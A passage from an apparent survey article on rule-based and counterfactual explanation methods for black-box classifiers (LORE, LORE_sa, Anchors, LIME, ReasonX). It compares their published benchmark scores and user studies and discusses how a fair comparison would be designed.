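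Newer methods change either the neighborhood or the surrogate. Like LORE, *ReasonX* can train a local tree, but it generates the neighborhood at random. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) introduces ILLUME, whose rules can limit weighted sums of features, as in "income plus savings below 2,000". An ordinary decision tree would need many thresholds to approximate such a condition. ILLUME's explanations count as valid only when the surrogate and the black box agree on the instance, which the original LORE didn't require.

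Other work combines local rules into a description of the whole model. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed repeatedly merging similar explanations. The later method GLocalX also builds a global explanation from local ones, and *ExplainReduce* (2025) pairs it with LORE. Errors in the local trees can carry over into the combined rules, so a global summary also needs checking against the black box.

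## What does a counterfactual rule tell the person affected?

LORE's decision tree also contains paths that lead to the other class, and LORE turns some of these into counterfactual rules. Someone who was refused a loan may find these rules more useful than the rule for the refusal, because they describe what would have to be different for the model to grant the loan.

Most counterfactual methods return a single counterfactual example, which is an altered version of the instance that gets a different prediction. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for an altered input z that keeps this sum small:

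λ(f(z) − y′)² + d(x, z)

Here f(z) is the model's output for z, y′ is the desired output, and d(x, z) is the distance from the instance x to z. The constant λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance.

For a loan applicant who earns 800, a counterfactual example might be "the same applicant with an income of 901". A counterfactual rule might be "income above 900, and everything else as it is now". Guidotti and colleagues prefer rules because they describe a region rather than a single point. If the applicant gets a job offer that pays 1,100, the rule covers that income, but he can't tell from the example whether it would be enough.

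### Which changes would get the loan?

The loan example for LORE_sa uses a slightly different tree from the one in the previous section. The applicant is a 22-year-old man who earns 800 and has no car. The tree denies him a loan because he is male, at most 25 and earns at most 900. Four paths in the tree lead to a loan:

| Conditions on the path | Conditions he fails | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
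| age at most 25, male, income above 900 | income | 1 |
| age 18 to 25, female | sex | 1 |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, has a car | age, car | 2 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE and LORE_sa keep only the paths with the fewest failed conditions, a requirement called minimality. Here, the first two paths become the counterfactual rules.

Minimality doesn't account for how hard each change is. If the first path required an income above 10,000, it would still need only one change, so LORE would still choose it over a path that needs two easy changes.

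The conditions the applicant already meets matter too. The income rule applies only up to the age of 25. If he takes four years to raise his income to 1,000, he will be 26, and the tree will deny him again unless he has also bought a car.

LORE can also turn a counterfactual rule into an example by changing only the features that fail a condition and moving each one just past the nearest limit. The income rule, for instance, gives an income slightly above 900. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) finds the nearest region with the desired prediction and projects the instance onto it, which gives the closest possible counterfactual.

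### Changes that the applicant can't make

The second rule is useless as advice, since the applicant can't be expected to change his sex. LORE_sa therefore accepts constraints that forbid a feature from changing, increasing or decreasing. A counterfactual rule is called actionable if it satisfies these constraints, and only the income rule does when sex is fixed.

LORE_sa's formal test of whether a rule respects the user's constraints is stricter than necessary. It accepts a rule only if the rule's conditions guarantee the constraints. If the user fixes the applicant's age at 22, the test, taken literally, rejects even the income rule, because its condition "age at most 25" also allows other ages. It would make more sense to check whether any input satisfies both the rule and the constraints.

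Constraints can also link features. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* gives the example that if the advice is to get a higher degree, the person's age must rise by at least four years.

In tests of LORE_sa, constraints reduced the number of counterfactual rules, and the remaining rules required more changes on average. The discarded rules may also be the most revealing. The rule about sex can't help the applicant get a loan, but it shows that the tree would grant one to a woman with the same income. LORE_sa's developers similarly say that a counterfactual rule for COMPAS that changes a defendant's race doesn't help the defendant, but that a judge might want to see it before relying on the system.

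### Does the black box agree?

A counterfactual rule describes the surrogate tree, so the black box may still reject an applicant who follows it. In 2018 experiments by Guidotti and colleagues, the tree and the black box agreed on 96.2% of the original instances, but on average only 58.8% of the counterfactual instances. About four in ten suggested changes would therefore have failed.

The table compares LORE with the simpler neighborhoods from the previous section. The last column is an F1 score for all neighbors that satisfy the counterfactual rules.

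| Neighborhood | Agreement on counterfactual instances | Fidelity within the counterfactual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 0.588 | 0.756 |
| 100 nearest real records | 0.349 | 0.583 |
| Nearest records plus random inputs | 0.494 | 0.712 |
| The same, reduced to selected inputs | 0.501 | 0.708 |
| The same, balanced by oversampling | 0.491 | 0.733 |

The genetic algorithm had no clear advantage over oversampling in classifying the original instance. It did better on counterfactual instances, but its advice was still unreliable.

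One likely reason is that LORE places each counterfactual instance at the edge of the rule's region. If the tree's threshold is 900 and the black box's cutoff is 950, an income of 901 will fail, while 1,000 will succeed. An applicant who aims well past the threshold is therefore usually safer, provided the rule has no upper limit.

LORE_sa adds a check that runs each counterfactual instance through the black box and discards those that don't change the prediction. Each check tests only one point, so the black box may still classify other applicants who satisfy the same rule as refused.

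LORE_sa's developers also compared its counterfactual instances with those from a brute-force search and an optimization method from the Alibi library. The brute-force search found the closest counterfactuals, with LORE_sa not far behind and the optimization method last. To assess plausibility, they measured each counterfactual's distance to the nearest real record and how much it looked like an outlier. LORE_sa came first or second on both measures. For one COMPAS defendant, the optimization method suggested an age of 17.31 and 4.34 prior offenses.

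Even when the black box's output matches the rule's prediction, the advice is about the model's inputs. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) argues that counterfactual methods for black boxes have no causal basis and can present spurious correlations as causes. For example, a model may grant loans to car owners because they tend to be wealthier. Buying a car might get the applicant a loan, but it would leave him with less money to repay it.

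### How counterfactuals can build factual rules

A factual rule explains the current prediction. It holds for every possible input exactly when no counterfactual satisfies it, because any counterfactual that did would be an exception.

In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu illustrate the two kinds of explanation with Bob, a smoker whose life insurance application fails. The counterfactual is that he would get insurance if he stopped smoking. The factual rule is that the insurer refuses everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140. Stopping smoking works for Bob only because the rule would then no longer apply to him.

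As in the first loan model, a successful change has to break every rule that has no exceptions. Geng and colleagues use this to build such rules with an existing program for finding counterfactuals. In outline:

1. Start with a candidate rule, which can be empty.
2. Search for an input that satisfies the rule but gets the other prediction.
3. If the search finds one, add a condition that this input breaks and go back to step 2.
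4. If the search finds nothing, return the rule.

In the first loan model, the applicant has a low income and is young and jobless. Starting from an empty rule, the search might find that the applicant would get the loan with a higher income, so the program adds "low income" to the rule. With income held low, the only remaining counterfactual is an older applicant with a job. Adding either "young" or "jobless" excludes that counterfactual and completes the rule.

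Checking a rule exhaustively is far too slow for large tables. One of the datasets in the paper has 34 features. If each has N possible values, a rule that fixes ten features leaves N^24 combinations to check. Counterfactual programs try only some of these combinations. They can disprove a rule by finding one exception, but if a program that samples combinations finds none, an exception may still exist.

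The team reports that, on the Adult dataset, its greedy version produced only rules without exceptions or unnecessary conditions. By the same standard, 87.0 percent of Anchors' rules had exceptions, as did 97.4 percent of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's set cover method, though neither of these methods guarantees rules without exceptions.

### Asking a tree further questions

LORE returns a fixed set of counterfactual rules. *ReasonX* presents a tool that lets users add conditions and ask again. It works on a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for a black box:

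1. The tool converts each path in the tree into a set of linear inequalities.
2. The user describes the current instance and a hypothetical one with a different prediction, then adds constraints, such as "age can't decrease".
3. The tool combines the paths for the two predictions with the constraints and discards any combination that contradicts itself.
4. The remaining combinations give the counterfactual rules. The user can also ask for the closest point in each region, or withdraw a constraint and try again.

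For example, suppose a tree refuses anyone whose income and savings add up to less than 5,000. An applicant has 2,000 of each and can't change their income. The tool would return "savings of at least 3,000". If the user leaves the current savings unspecified, which the tool also allows, the result applies to every refused applicant with an income of 2,000.

If the bank retrains its model and raises the required total to 6,000, the applicant will need savings of 4,000. If they followed the earlier advice and saved 3,000, they would be refused again. The tool can look for changes that satisfy both the old and new trees, but only if the user already has both, because it can't predict how a future model will behave.

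The paper demonstrates this on Adult, with two trees trained on different halves of the data. For a 61-year-old whom both trees place in the lower income class, the first tree's prediction would change in either of two cases:

- a capital gain above 5,095.50 and up to 5,316.50;
- a capital gain above 7,055.50.

The second tree's lowest threshold is 5,119, so a gain of 5,100 would change only the first tree's prediction. A gain of 6,000 lies outside both of the first tree's regions. Someone who saw only the closest example, a gain of 5,095.51, would have no reason to suspect this gap.

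When the tree is a surrogate, ReasonX can test a whole region against the black box. By default, it draws 10,000 random points from the region and reports the share that get the desired prediction. For one rule about an XGBoost model, an ensemble of boosted trees, the share was 0.998. The test requires limits on every continuous feature and fixed values for all the others. It also samples the region evenly, so the share among real people who satisfy the rule could differ.

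The developers compared ReasonX with DiCE, a popular method for generating several counterfactuals. On the Adult dataset, with no constraints and a surrogate tree of depth 3, ReasonX's closest counterfactual was at an average distance of 0.065, compared with 0.821 for DiCE at its best. However, ReasonX found a counterfactual for only 96 percent of instances, while DiCE always found one. The distances should also be read with some caution, because a point just across the surrogate's boundary may not have crossed the black box's.

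The tool's interface is Python code for developers, so a loan applicant would need someone else to ask the questions. Its creators haven't yet tested it with users.

### Do counterfactual explanations help people?

Researchers have proposed more than 100 ways to generate counterfactuals, but have rarely tested them on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers, of which only 21 percent included any user testing. Their own experiment and a more recent one measured how well people understood or used a model, but neither asked participants to reverse a decision about themselves.

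Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people to predict the output of a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. Each participant judged 40 cases with feedback, then another 40 without feedback or explanations. During the first 40, each group saw a different kind of message:

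- counterfactual: with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit;
- causal: "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units";
- control: "John is over the limit".

| Group | Participants | Share of correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 0.636 | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 43 | 0.614 | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 43 | 0.590 | 25.86 | 23.12 |

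The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations and trusted the app more than the causal group did, although neither group's ratings differed significantly from the control group's.

This doesn't show that counterfactual rules are better than factual rules. The causal message named only one feature value, which isn't a set of conditions sufficient for the prediction. The counterfactual message was a single example and didn't give the range of values that would change the prediction.

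People also predicted the app's output more accurately when they had to consider gender or stomach fullness than when they had to consider weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. With practice, they improved only on gender and stomach fullness. A rule about having a car may therefore be easier to learn from than one with an income threshold.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared single counterfactual examples with counterfactuals that give ranges. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, feature importance scores from SHAP, a single counterfactual example, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. The ranges are similar to the conditions in a counterfactual rule. Participants estimated house prices with help from a model, and the counterfactuals showed what would lower the model's estimate by 50,000.

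In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's estimate and the explanation before giving their own. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The group with single examples also made smaller errors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079). The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges are better than single examples.

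For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the price and the model's output before seeing either. None of the explanations significantly improved these estimates. The ranges seem to have helped people use a prediction they were shown, but not predict the model's output for a new house.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group when they could see all ten features of the house, but not when the researchers hid three of them. Röber and colleagues treat choosing the model as a sign of trust. They used only one model, so the experiment can't show whether ranges would also help people notice when a model is wrong.

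## How do rule methods score in automated comparisons?

In an automated comparison, a program, rather than a reader, applies each explanation to other inputs and counts how often the result matches the black box's output. A program can easily score thousands of explanations, but the scores depend on which inputs it tries and how it uses each explanation.

### A simulated reader for anchors and LIME

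Ribeiro and colleagues split Adult, the recidivism data and Lending Club into three parts each. They trained the models on the first part, generated an anchor and a LIME explanation for every record in the second, and had a program apply each explanation to every record in the third. Precision is the share of the program's predictions that were correct, and coverage is the share of records for which it made a prediction.

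The program predicts an anchor's class for records that satisfy the anchor's rule and makes no prediction for the others. LIME's weights don't specify which records they apply to, so the team simulated two kinds of reader. One applies the weights to every record. The other predicts only when the weights give a probability above a threshold, which the team set separately for each dataset and model so that LIME's average precision equaled that of the anchors.

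| Dataset and model | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME, used everywhere | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME, at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
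| Recidivism, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Recidivism, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending Club, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending Club, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending Club, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors have higher precision than LIME in every comparison, but a reader using an anchor usually makes no prediction, while a reader using LIME always makes one. For boosted trees on Adult, an average anchor would give about 97 predictions per 1,000 records, roughly four of them wrong. LIME would give 1,000 predictions, 190 of them wrong. Someone who had to predict every record would probably do better with LIME, because the anchor doesn't cover the other 903.

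At equal precision, neither LIME nor anchors is clearly better. LIME has larger coverage in five of the nine rows and anchors in four. On Adult, LIME covers about twice as many records. On Lending Club, anchors cover more, perhaps because a very high or very low credit score is enough to determine the prediction, so a rule with one condition can cover many loans.

The coverage figures for LIME are also a best case, because the team used the test set to choose the thresholds and a real reader couldn't do that. The thresholds ranged from 67 to 91 percent.

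On the recidivism data, a single anchor for the boosted trees covers 4.8 percent of records on average, but ten anchors chosen to maximize their combined coverage cover about 50 percent.

### Conflicts in an independent rerun

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* repeated this setup with random forests as a fourth type of model. It checked how often anchors contradict each other. For every pair of anchors with different predictions, a solver looked for an input that could satisfy both. The paper didn't repeat the comparison with LIME.

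All 12 combinations of dataset and model had conflicts. The share of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.25 percent, for the random forest on the recidivism data, to 9.38 percent, for logistic regression on Lending Club. The longest anchor in each combination had between 12 and 17 conditions.

One possible input is enough to make a pair conflict, even if no such person ever applies for a loan. The percentages therefore don't show how many people would get contradictory explanations.

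The paper suggests that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts. Lending Club doesn't fit this well, because logistic regression had the most conflicts there even though its test accuracy of 83.5 percent nearly matched the best model's 83.6. The breadth of the rules may matter more. On all three datasets, logistic regression had the anchors with the largest coverage in the 2018 test and the most conflicts in the rerun.

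### LORE against LIME and Anchors

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME by hit rate (agreement with the black box on the instance being explained). They tried LIME with two to ten features and kept its best score.

| Black box | German credit: LORE | German credit: LIME | COMPAS: LORE | COMPAS: LIME | Adult: LORE | Adult: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.941 | 0.826 | 0.901 | 0.824 |
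| Neural network | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE has a higher hit rate than LIME in six of the nine comparisons, including all three with random forests. LIME's is clearly higher for the neural network on Adult. A high hit rate doesn't show much, though, because it covers only the instance being explained. Anchors would score 1 automatically, since an anchor takes its class from the black box.

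LORE had higher and more consistent fidelity than LIME, but each method's fidelity was measured on its own neighborhood of synthetic inputs. LIME's inputs were more spread out, so its linear model had to match the black box over a wider area.

Guidotti and colleagues report that LORE's rules have similar average precision to those from Anchors and consistently larger coverage. They measured coverage on the test records they were explaining and precision on the neighborhood around each one. A balanced neighborhood can inflate a LORE rule's precision, so the similar scores don't show that the two kinds of rule are equally reliable in practice.

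The team also put Anchors through the same ten-run stability test as LORE. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the features in the rules:

| Dataset | Neural network: LORE | Neural network: Anchors | Support vector machine: LORE | Support vector machine: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| COMPAS | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

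LORE was more stable than Anchors throughout, though only slightly on COMPAS. The lowest score for Anchors was 0.32, about the score for two rules that each use two features and share one of them.

This measure compares only which features appear, so "income at most 900" and "income at most 1,400" count as the same, although they imply different advice. This favors LORE, because its thresholds can change with each random neighborhood, while Anchors takes its thresholds from fixed bins.

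### LORE_sa has broader but less precise rules

LORE_sa's developers compared it with Anchors, LIME, SHAP, MAPLE (which produces feature weights) and BRL (which learns a list of rules). LORE_sa's rules averaged 4.0 conditions and only BRL gave shorter explanations, so Anchors must have averaged more than four.

The developers measured instability in two ways. The first compares five explanations of the same instance and takes the largest difference between any two. SHAP did best, but the developers note that they gave it a single reference input, which limits how much its explanations can vary. The second takes the five real records closest to the instance and checks whether their explanations differ more than the records do. On this measure, only SHAP and MAPLE were more stable than LORE_sa, and both gave longer explanations.

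Both LORE and LORE_sa had higher average coverage and precision than Anchors. But LORE_sa's precision was only 0.77, so that of Anchors must have been lower, even though its search has a default target of 0.95. Either the inputs used for scoring differed from those Anchors had sampled, or many of its searches ended without a valid anchor. Either way, the result is weak evidence about anchors that do meet their threshold.

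The developers rank LORE_sa first among the rule methods by the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. Calculated from the averages, this is about 0.75 for LORE_sa and 0.66 for the original LORE. But LORE_sa's rules fail 23 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for LORE's, so someone who needs to rely on a rule would probably prefer LORE.

In another test, on synthetic models whose logic the developers knew, LORE_sa identified the relevant features better than competing methods only when there were 16 or fewer features.

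### Anchors and ReasonX on 100 people

*ReasonX* reports a comparison on 100 instances from the Adult dataset, with boosted trees as the black box. ReasonX took its rules from one global surrogate tree. Both methods had to meet a minimum precision, which the paper calls confidence.

| Method | Minimum precision | Instances with a rule | Conditions | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
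| Anchors | 0.80 | 100 | 1.62 | 0.887 | 0.234 |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100 | 1.72 | 0.893 | 0.225 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100 | 2.66 | 0.930 | 0.174 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 3 | 0.80 | 81 | 2.98 | 0.964 | 0.607 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 3 | 0.90 | 76 | 2.97 | 0.974 | 0.645 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 3 | 0.95 | 70 | 2.97 | 0.979 | 0.694 |
| ReasonX, tree depth 5 | 0.95 | 76 | 4.00 | 0.988 | 0.602 |

Raising the minimum precision from 0.80 to 0.95 made anchors about one condition longer and cut their coverage by a quarter. ReasonX instead returned fewer rules, with higher average coverage.

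That rise comes from dropping the harder cases. If every instance without a rule counts as zero coverage, the depth-3 tree's average coverage is 0.49 at all three settings, which is still at least twice that of Anchors.

Anchors returned a rule every time, but its average precision was below the required minimum when that was set to 0.90 or 0.95, so at least some rules must have missed it. ReasonX returns no rule when it can't meet the minimum, which makes its average precision look better by comparison.

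ReasonX's high coverage also has a drawback. Rules from one tree can't overlap, so with an average coverage of 0.694, one rule must cover at least 69 percent of the records and any other can cover at most 31 percent. Most of the 70 people must therefore have received the same rule, and they might learn more about their own case from a narrower anchor.

Two of ReasonX's three developers had also worked on LORE. They don't claim that ReasonX outperforms specialized methods, and they haven't yet compared it with Anchors on other datasets.

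### Why the figures can't be pooled

The same method can get very different scores on the same dataset. For boosted trees on Adult with τ at 0.95, the average coverage of Anchors was 9.7 percent in the 2018 test and 17.4 percent in the ReasonX comparison. For the 2018 test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained the model on a balanced version of the data. The ReasonX version had eight features and about three people in the lower income class for every one in the higher class.

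Scores also depend on the task. When Yu and colleagues ran Anchors on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the rules had an average coverage of 0.17 on SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences, and 0.50 on AG News, a dataset of news articles.

The choice of inputs changes a rule's coverage and precision, even when the model and the rule stay the same. The earlier model refuses every applicant with an income below 1,000. Among all applicants in that example, the rule "income at most 1,100, therefore refuse" covers 33 percent and has a precision of 0.875. If a method instead generates a neighborhood with incomes spread evenly from 700 to 1,300, half of them on each side of the model's cutoff, the same rule covers 67 percent and has a precision of 0.75.

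The published comparisons use several such sets of inputs:

| Comparison | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | held-out real records | held-out real records |
| Guidotti and colleagues | synthetic neighborhood | real records being explained |
| LORE_sa's developers | synthetic neighborhood | synthetic neighborhood |
| *ReasonX*, for Anchors | figures from the Anchors software | figures from the Anchors software |

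LORE_sa's coverage of 0.74 and Anchors' 9.7 percent therefore do not show that LORE_sa's rules apply to nearly eight times as many people.

Newer papers continue this practice. *ABLE* (2025), which introduces another way to build local models, measures each competing method's fidelity on inputs from that method's own sampling procedure. It measures stability by adding a little noise to the instance, so its stability scores can't be compared with LORE's, which come from repeated runs on an unchanged instance.

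Sarpong and Commey note that researchers often use Anchors as a baseline for feature-weight methods, although it doesn't produce weights. *ProfileXAI* (2025), for example, scores Anchors, LIME and SHAP on infidelity, a measure designed for feature weights. LIME did best on infidelity and robustness, while Anchors gave the shortest explanations, with three or four features compared with four or five for LIME and about eight for SHAP. To get an infidelity score for a rule, researchers must first turn the rule into numbers, for instance by giving every feature in it a 1 and every other feature a 0, so the score depends partly on how they do this.

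### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same black boxes and instances for every method and score all the rules on the same inputs. Held-out real records would measure how well a rule describes actual applicants. A second set of altered inputs could test the rule on edited applications, provided that none of the methods being compared generated that set.

The test would also need a consistent way to handle missing rules, such as counting them as zero coverage or comparing the methods only on instances where all of them found a valid rule. Reporting both results would show whether a method did well by avoiding difficult cases.

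Coverage is easiest to interpret when the methods have equal precision, as in the 2018 comparison of anchors and LIME. Testers should set any thresholds on separate validation data and not change them afterward. They should also give each method the same number of queries to the classifier. LORE_sa makes about ten times as many queries as the original LORE, so a difference in their scores may partly reflect the extra queries.

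A stability comparison should run every method the same number of times and account for thresholds as well as features. Testing slightly altered instances measures something different and should be scored separately.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* compares linear methods under a common setup. It limits each explanation to five features, uses 5,000 samples and measures errors on the same neighborhood distribution. LIME had the best fidelity, but the paper's two methods did better on relevance, meaning how much insight an explanation gives into the particular prediction. LIME's relevance error was about 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as theirs. Even under a common setup, the best method can depend on the measure, so a test of rule methods would need to report precision, coverage, length and stability separately.

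It would help if people with no stake in any of the methods ran the test, because Ribeiro and colleagues developed both Anchors and LIME, and LORE's developers ran the LORE comparisons. Even an independent test would assume that readers apply every rule correctly, which only experiments with people can check.

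## Do anchors help people predict a model better than feature weights?

Anchors help people avoid wrong predictions about a model, but there is little evidence that they help people predict more of its outputs. In the original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants who had seen an anchor were nearly always right when they chose to make a prediction, but they often chose not to. When Hase and Bansal (2020) required an answer every time in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, anchors had no clear effect, while LIME helped on one of two datasets.

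Both experiments measured simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output. In a forward simulation test, people study some of the model's predictions and then predict its output for new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. Ribeiro and colleagues ran only forward tests, while Hase and Bansal ran both.

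### An experiment that allowed "I don't know"

The participants in the 2018 study were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the Adult and recidivism datasets, they first looked at ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's output for ten random test records. They then saw one explanation and predicted ten records, and did the same after a second explanation. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other.

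The other two tasks involved a system that answers questions about pictures. Each student worked with two pictures, one explained by an anchor and the other by LIME, and predicted the system's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing the explanation. LIME's explanations listed at most five features, and anchors had one to five conditions.

The instructions were to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a person's predictions that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of cases for which they made one. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the share of all cases that people predicted correctly. (The estimate is rough, because the published precision may be an average over people instead of over answers.)

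| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Perceived coverage | Correct, out of all cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 29.8 |
| Adult | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Adult | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Adult | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Adult | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% | 35.7 |
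| Recidivism | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Recidivism | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 14.4 |
| Recidivism | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 46% | 24.4 |
| Recidivism | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 43% | 19.2 |
| First picture | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 24% | 18.7 |
| First picture | one LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 8.6 |
| First picture | one anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 21% | 13.9 |
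| Second picture | one LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 11.1 |
| Second picture | one anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 3.7 |

### What the anchors taught

For every 100 records in the Adult dataset, people who had seen one anchor predicted about 43 correctly, got none wrong and left 57 unanswered. With one LIME explanation, they got 61 right and 28 wrong. Without any explanation, they got 44 right and 36 wrong. Compared with no explanation, the anchor helped people abstain when they would have been wrong, but it didn't help them predict more records correctly.

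On the recidivism data, that caution also meant fewer correct predictions. Before seeing an explanation, people got about 53 of every 100 records right and 11 wrong. After seeing one anchor, they got only about one wrong, but just 24 right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they got just as few wrong and 54 right.

People's predictions were more precise with anchors than with LIME in four of the six comparisons. The exceptions were recidivism after one explanation (97.8 percent with anchors, 98.1 with LIME) and Adult after two (87.4 and 89.9 percent). In all six, people with LIME correctly predicted a larger share of all cases, though the difference was small for recidivism after two explanations.

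Whether abstaining is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. On Adult, after one explanation, people made about 18 more right predictions per 100 records with LIME than with the anchor, and 28 more wrong ones. The anchor is the better choice there if a wrong prediction does at least two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. On recidivism, also after one explanation, people made 30 more right predictions with LIME and less than one more wrong one, so the anchor would be hard to justify.

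Participants were also faster with anchors in every comparison. Several said that rules were easier to apply than LIME's weights were to combine, especially with more than one explanation. Some of the time saved may come from abstaining, since a reader can skip a record as soon as it fails one condition.

The perceived coverage of anchors is surprisingly high. The average anchor covered only about 10 percent of Adult records in the automated comparison, but people who had seen a single anchor made predictions for 43 percent. Either they saw unusually broad anchors or they also made predictions for records the rule didn't cover.

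### An experiment that required an answer

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They collected over 2,100 responses on two datasets, Adult and short excerpts from movie reviews, using a neural network as the model for each. Besides LIME and Anchors, they tested three methods of their own: one that shows a similar known example, one that shows edits leading to a different prediction, and one that combines the other four methods. Each participant saw one method on one dataset, and ten came back for a second combination.

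The forward test had four steps:

1. Study 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

Participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for a set of edited inputs twice, and the second time they also saw explanations of the original predictions. In both tests, a method's effect is the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

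The table gives this change in percentage points. Average accuracy in the first round was 70.7 percent on Adult and 62.7 percent on the reviews.

| Responses included | LIME: change | LIME: p-value | Anchors: change | Anchors: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, both tests | +11.25 | .014 | +5.01 | .234 |
| Movie reviews, both tests | +0.99 | .834 | +1.71 | .704 |
| Forward test, both datasets | +5.70 | .197 | +0.86 | .869 |
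| Counterfactual test, both datasets | +5.25 | .309 | +5.66 | .140 |

LIME on Adult is the only statistically significant result in the table, but it doesn't show that LIME works better than Anchors. Each method has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so the margin for their difference is about 12 points, twice the observed difference of 6.

The result for LIME also needs some caution. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets and then divided the same responses by type of test, which makes 20 comparisons. About one of these would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no explanation had any effect. Two were significant, the one for LIME and the one for the method that shows a similar example, in the counterfactual test.

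### How forced answers change the score

The same knowledge can produce very different scores in the two experiments, depending on whether participants may abstain. Suppose a participant remembers rules that cover 10 percent of the test inputs and are always right, and guesses on the rest with 70 percent accuracy. If they may abstain, they can answer only the covered inputs and reach a precision of 100 percent. If they have to answer everything, their accuracy is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70, or 73 percent, only 3 points better than guessing.

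Hase and Bansal's experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, because the margin of error for Anchors on Adult was 8.6 points. Reducing it to 3 points would have taken about eight times as much data.

Sixteen anchors can cover far more inputs than one, but people can only use the ones they remember. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. Hase and Bansal also didn't use the procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend for choosing anchors with a large combined coverage, because two of the other methods have no comparable measure of coverage. They acknowledge that LIME and Anchors might do better in the forward test if explanations were selected for coverage.

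In the counterfactual test, an anchor can be useful even after an edit breaks it. Half of the edited inputs kept the original prediction and half changed it. If a rule has no exceptions, every edit that changes the prediction breaks the rule. If the rule still applies after half of the other edits, a reader who predicts "no change" when it applies and "change" when it doesn't will be right 75 percent of the time. This may be why the estimated gain for Anchors was larger in the counterfactual test than in the forward test, although neither gain was significant.

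That strategy goes beyond what an anchor states, and people may not think of it. One review in the test called a film "bittersweet". The model labeled it positive, and the anchor was that single word. The edited version had "teary" instead, along with two other changes, and the model labeled it negative. Hase and Bansal point out that the anchor doesn't apply to the edited review. LIME gave five words with tiny weights, which suggested that the edits wouldn't matter. Across all five methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct after the explanations.

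### Guessing the true label

Someone who knows nothing about an accurate model can still predict its output well by knowing the correct answers. The network for Adult was correct about 83.5 percent of the time, so a person who could always tell who earns more than $50,000 would predict its output just as often. Hase and Bansal prevented this by selecting equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so that a person who always knew the true label would score 50 percent.

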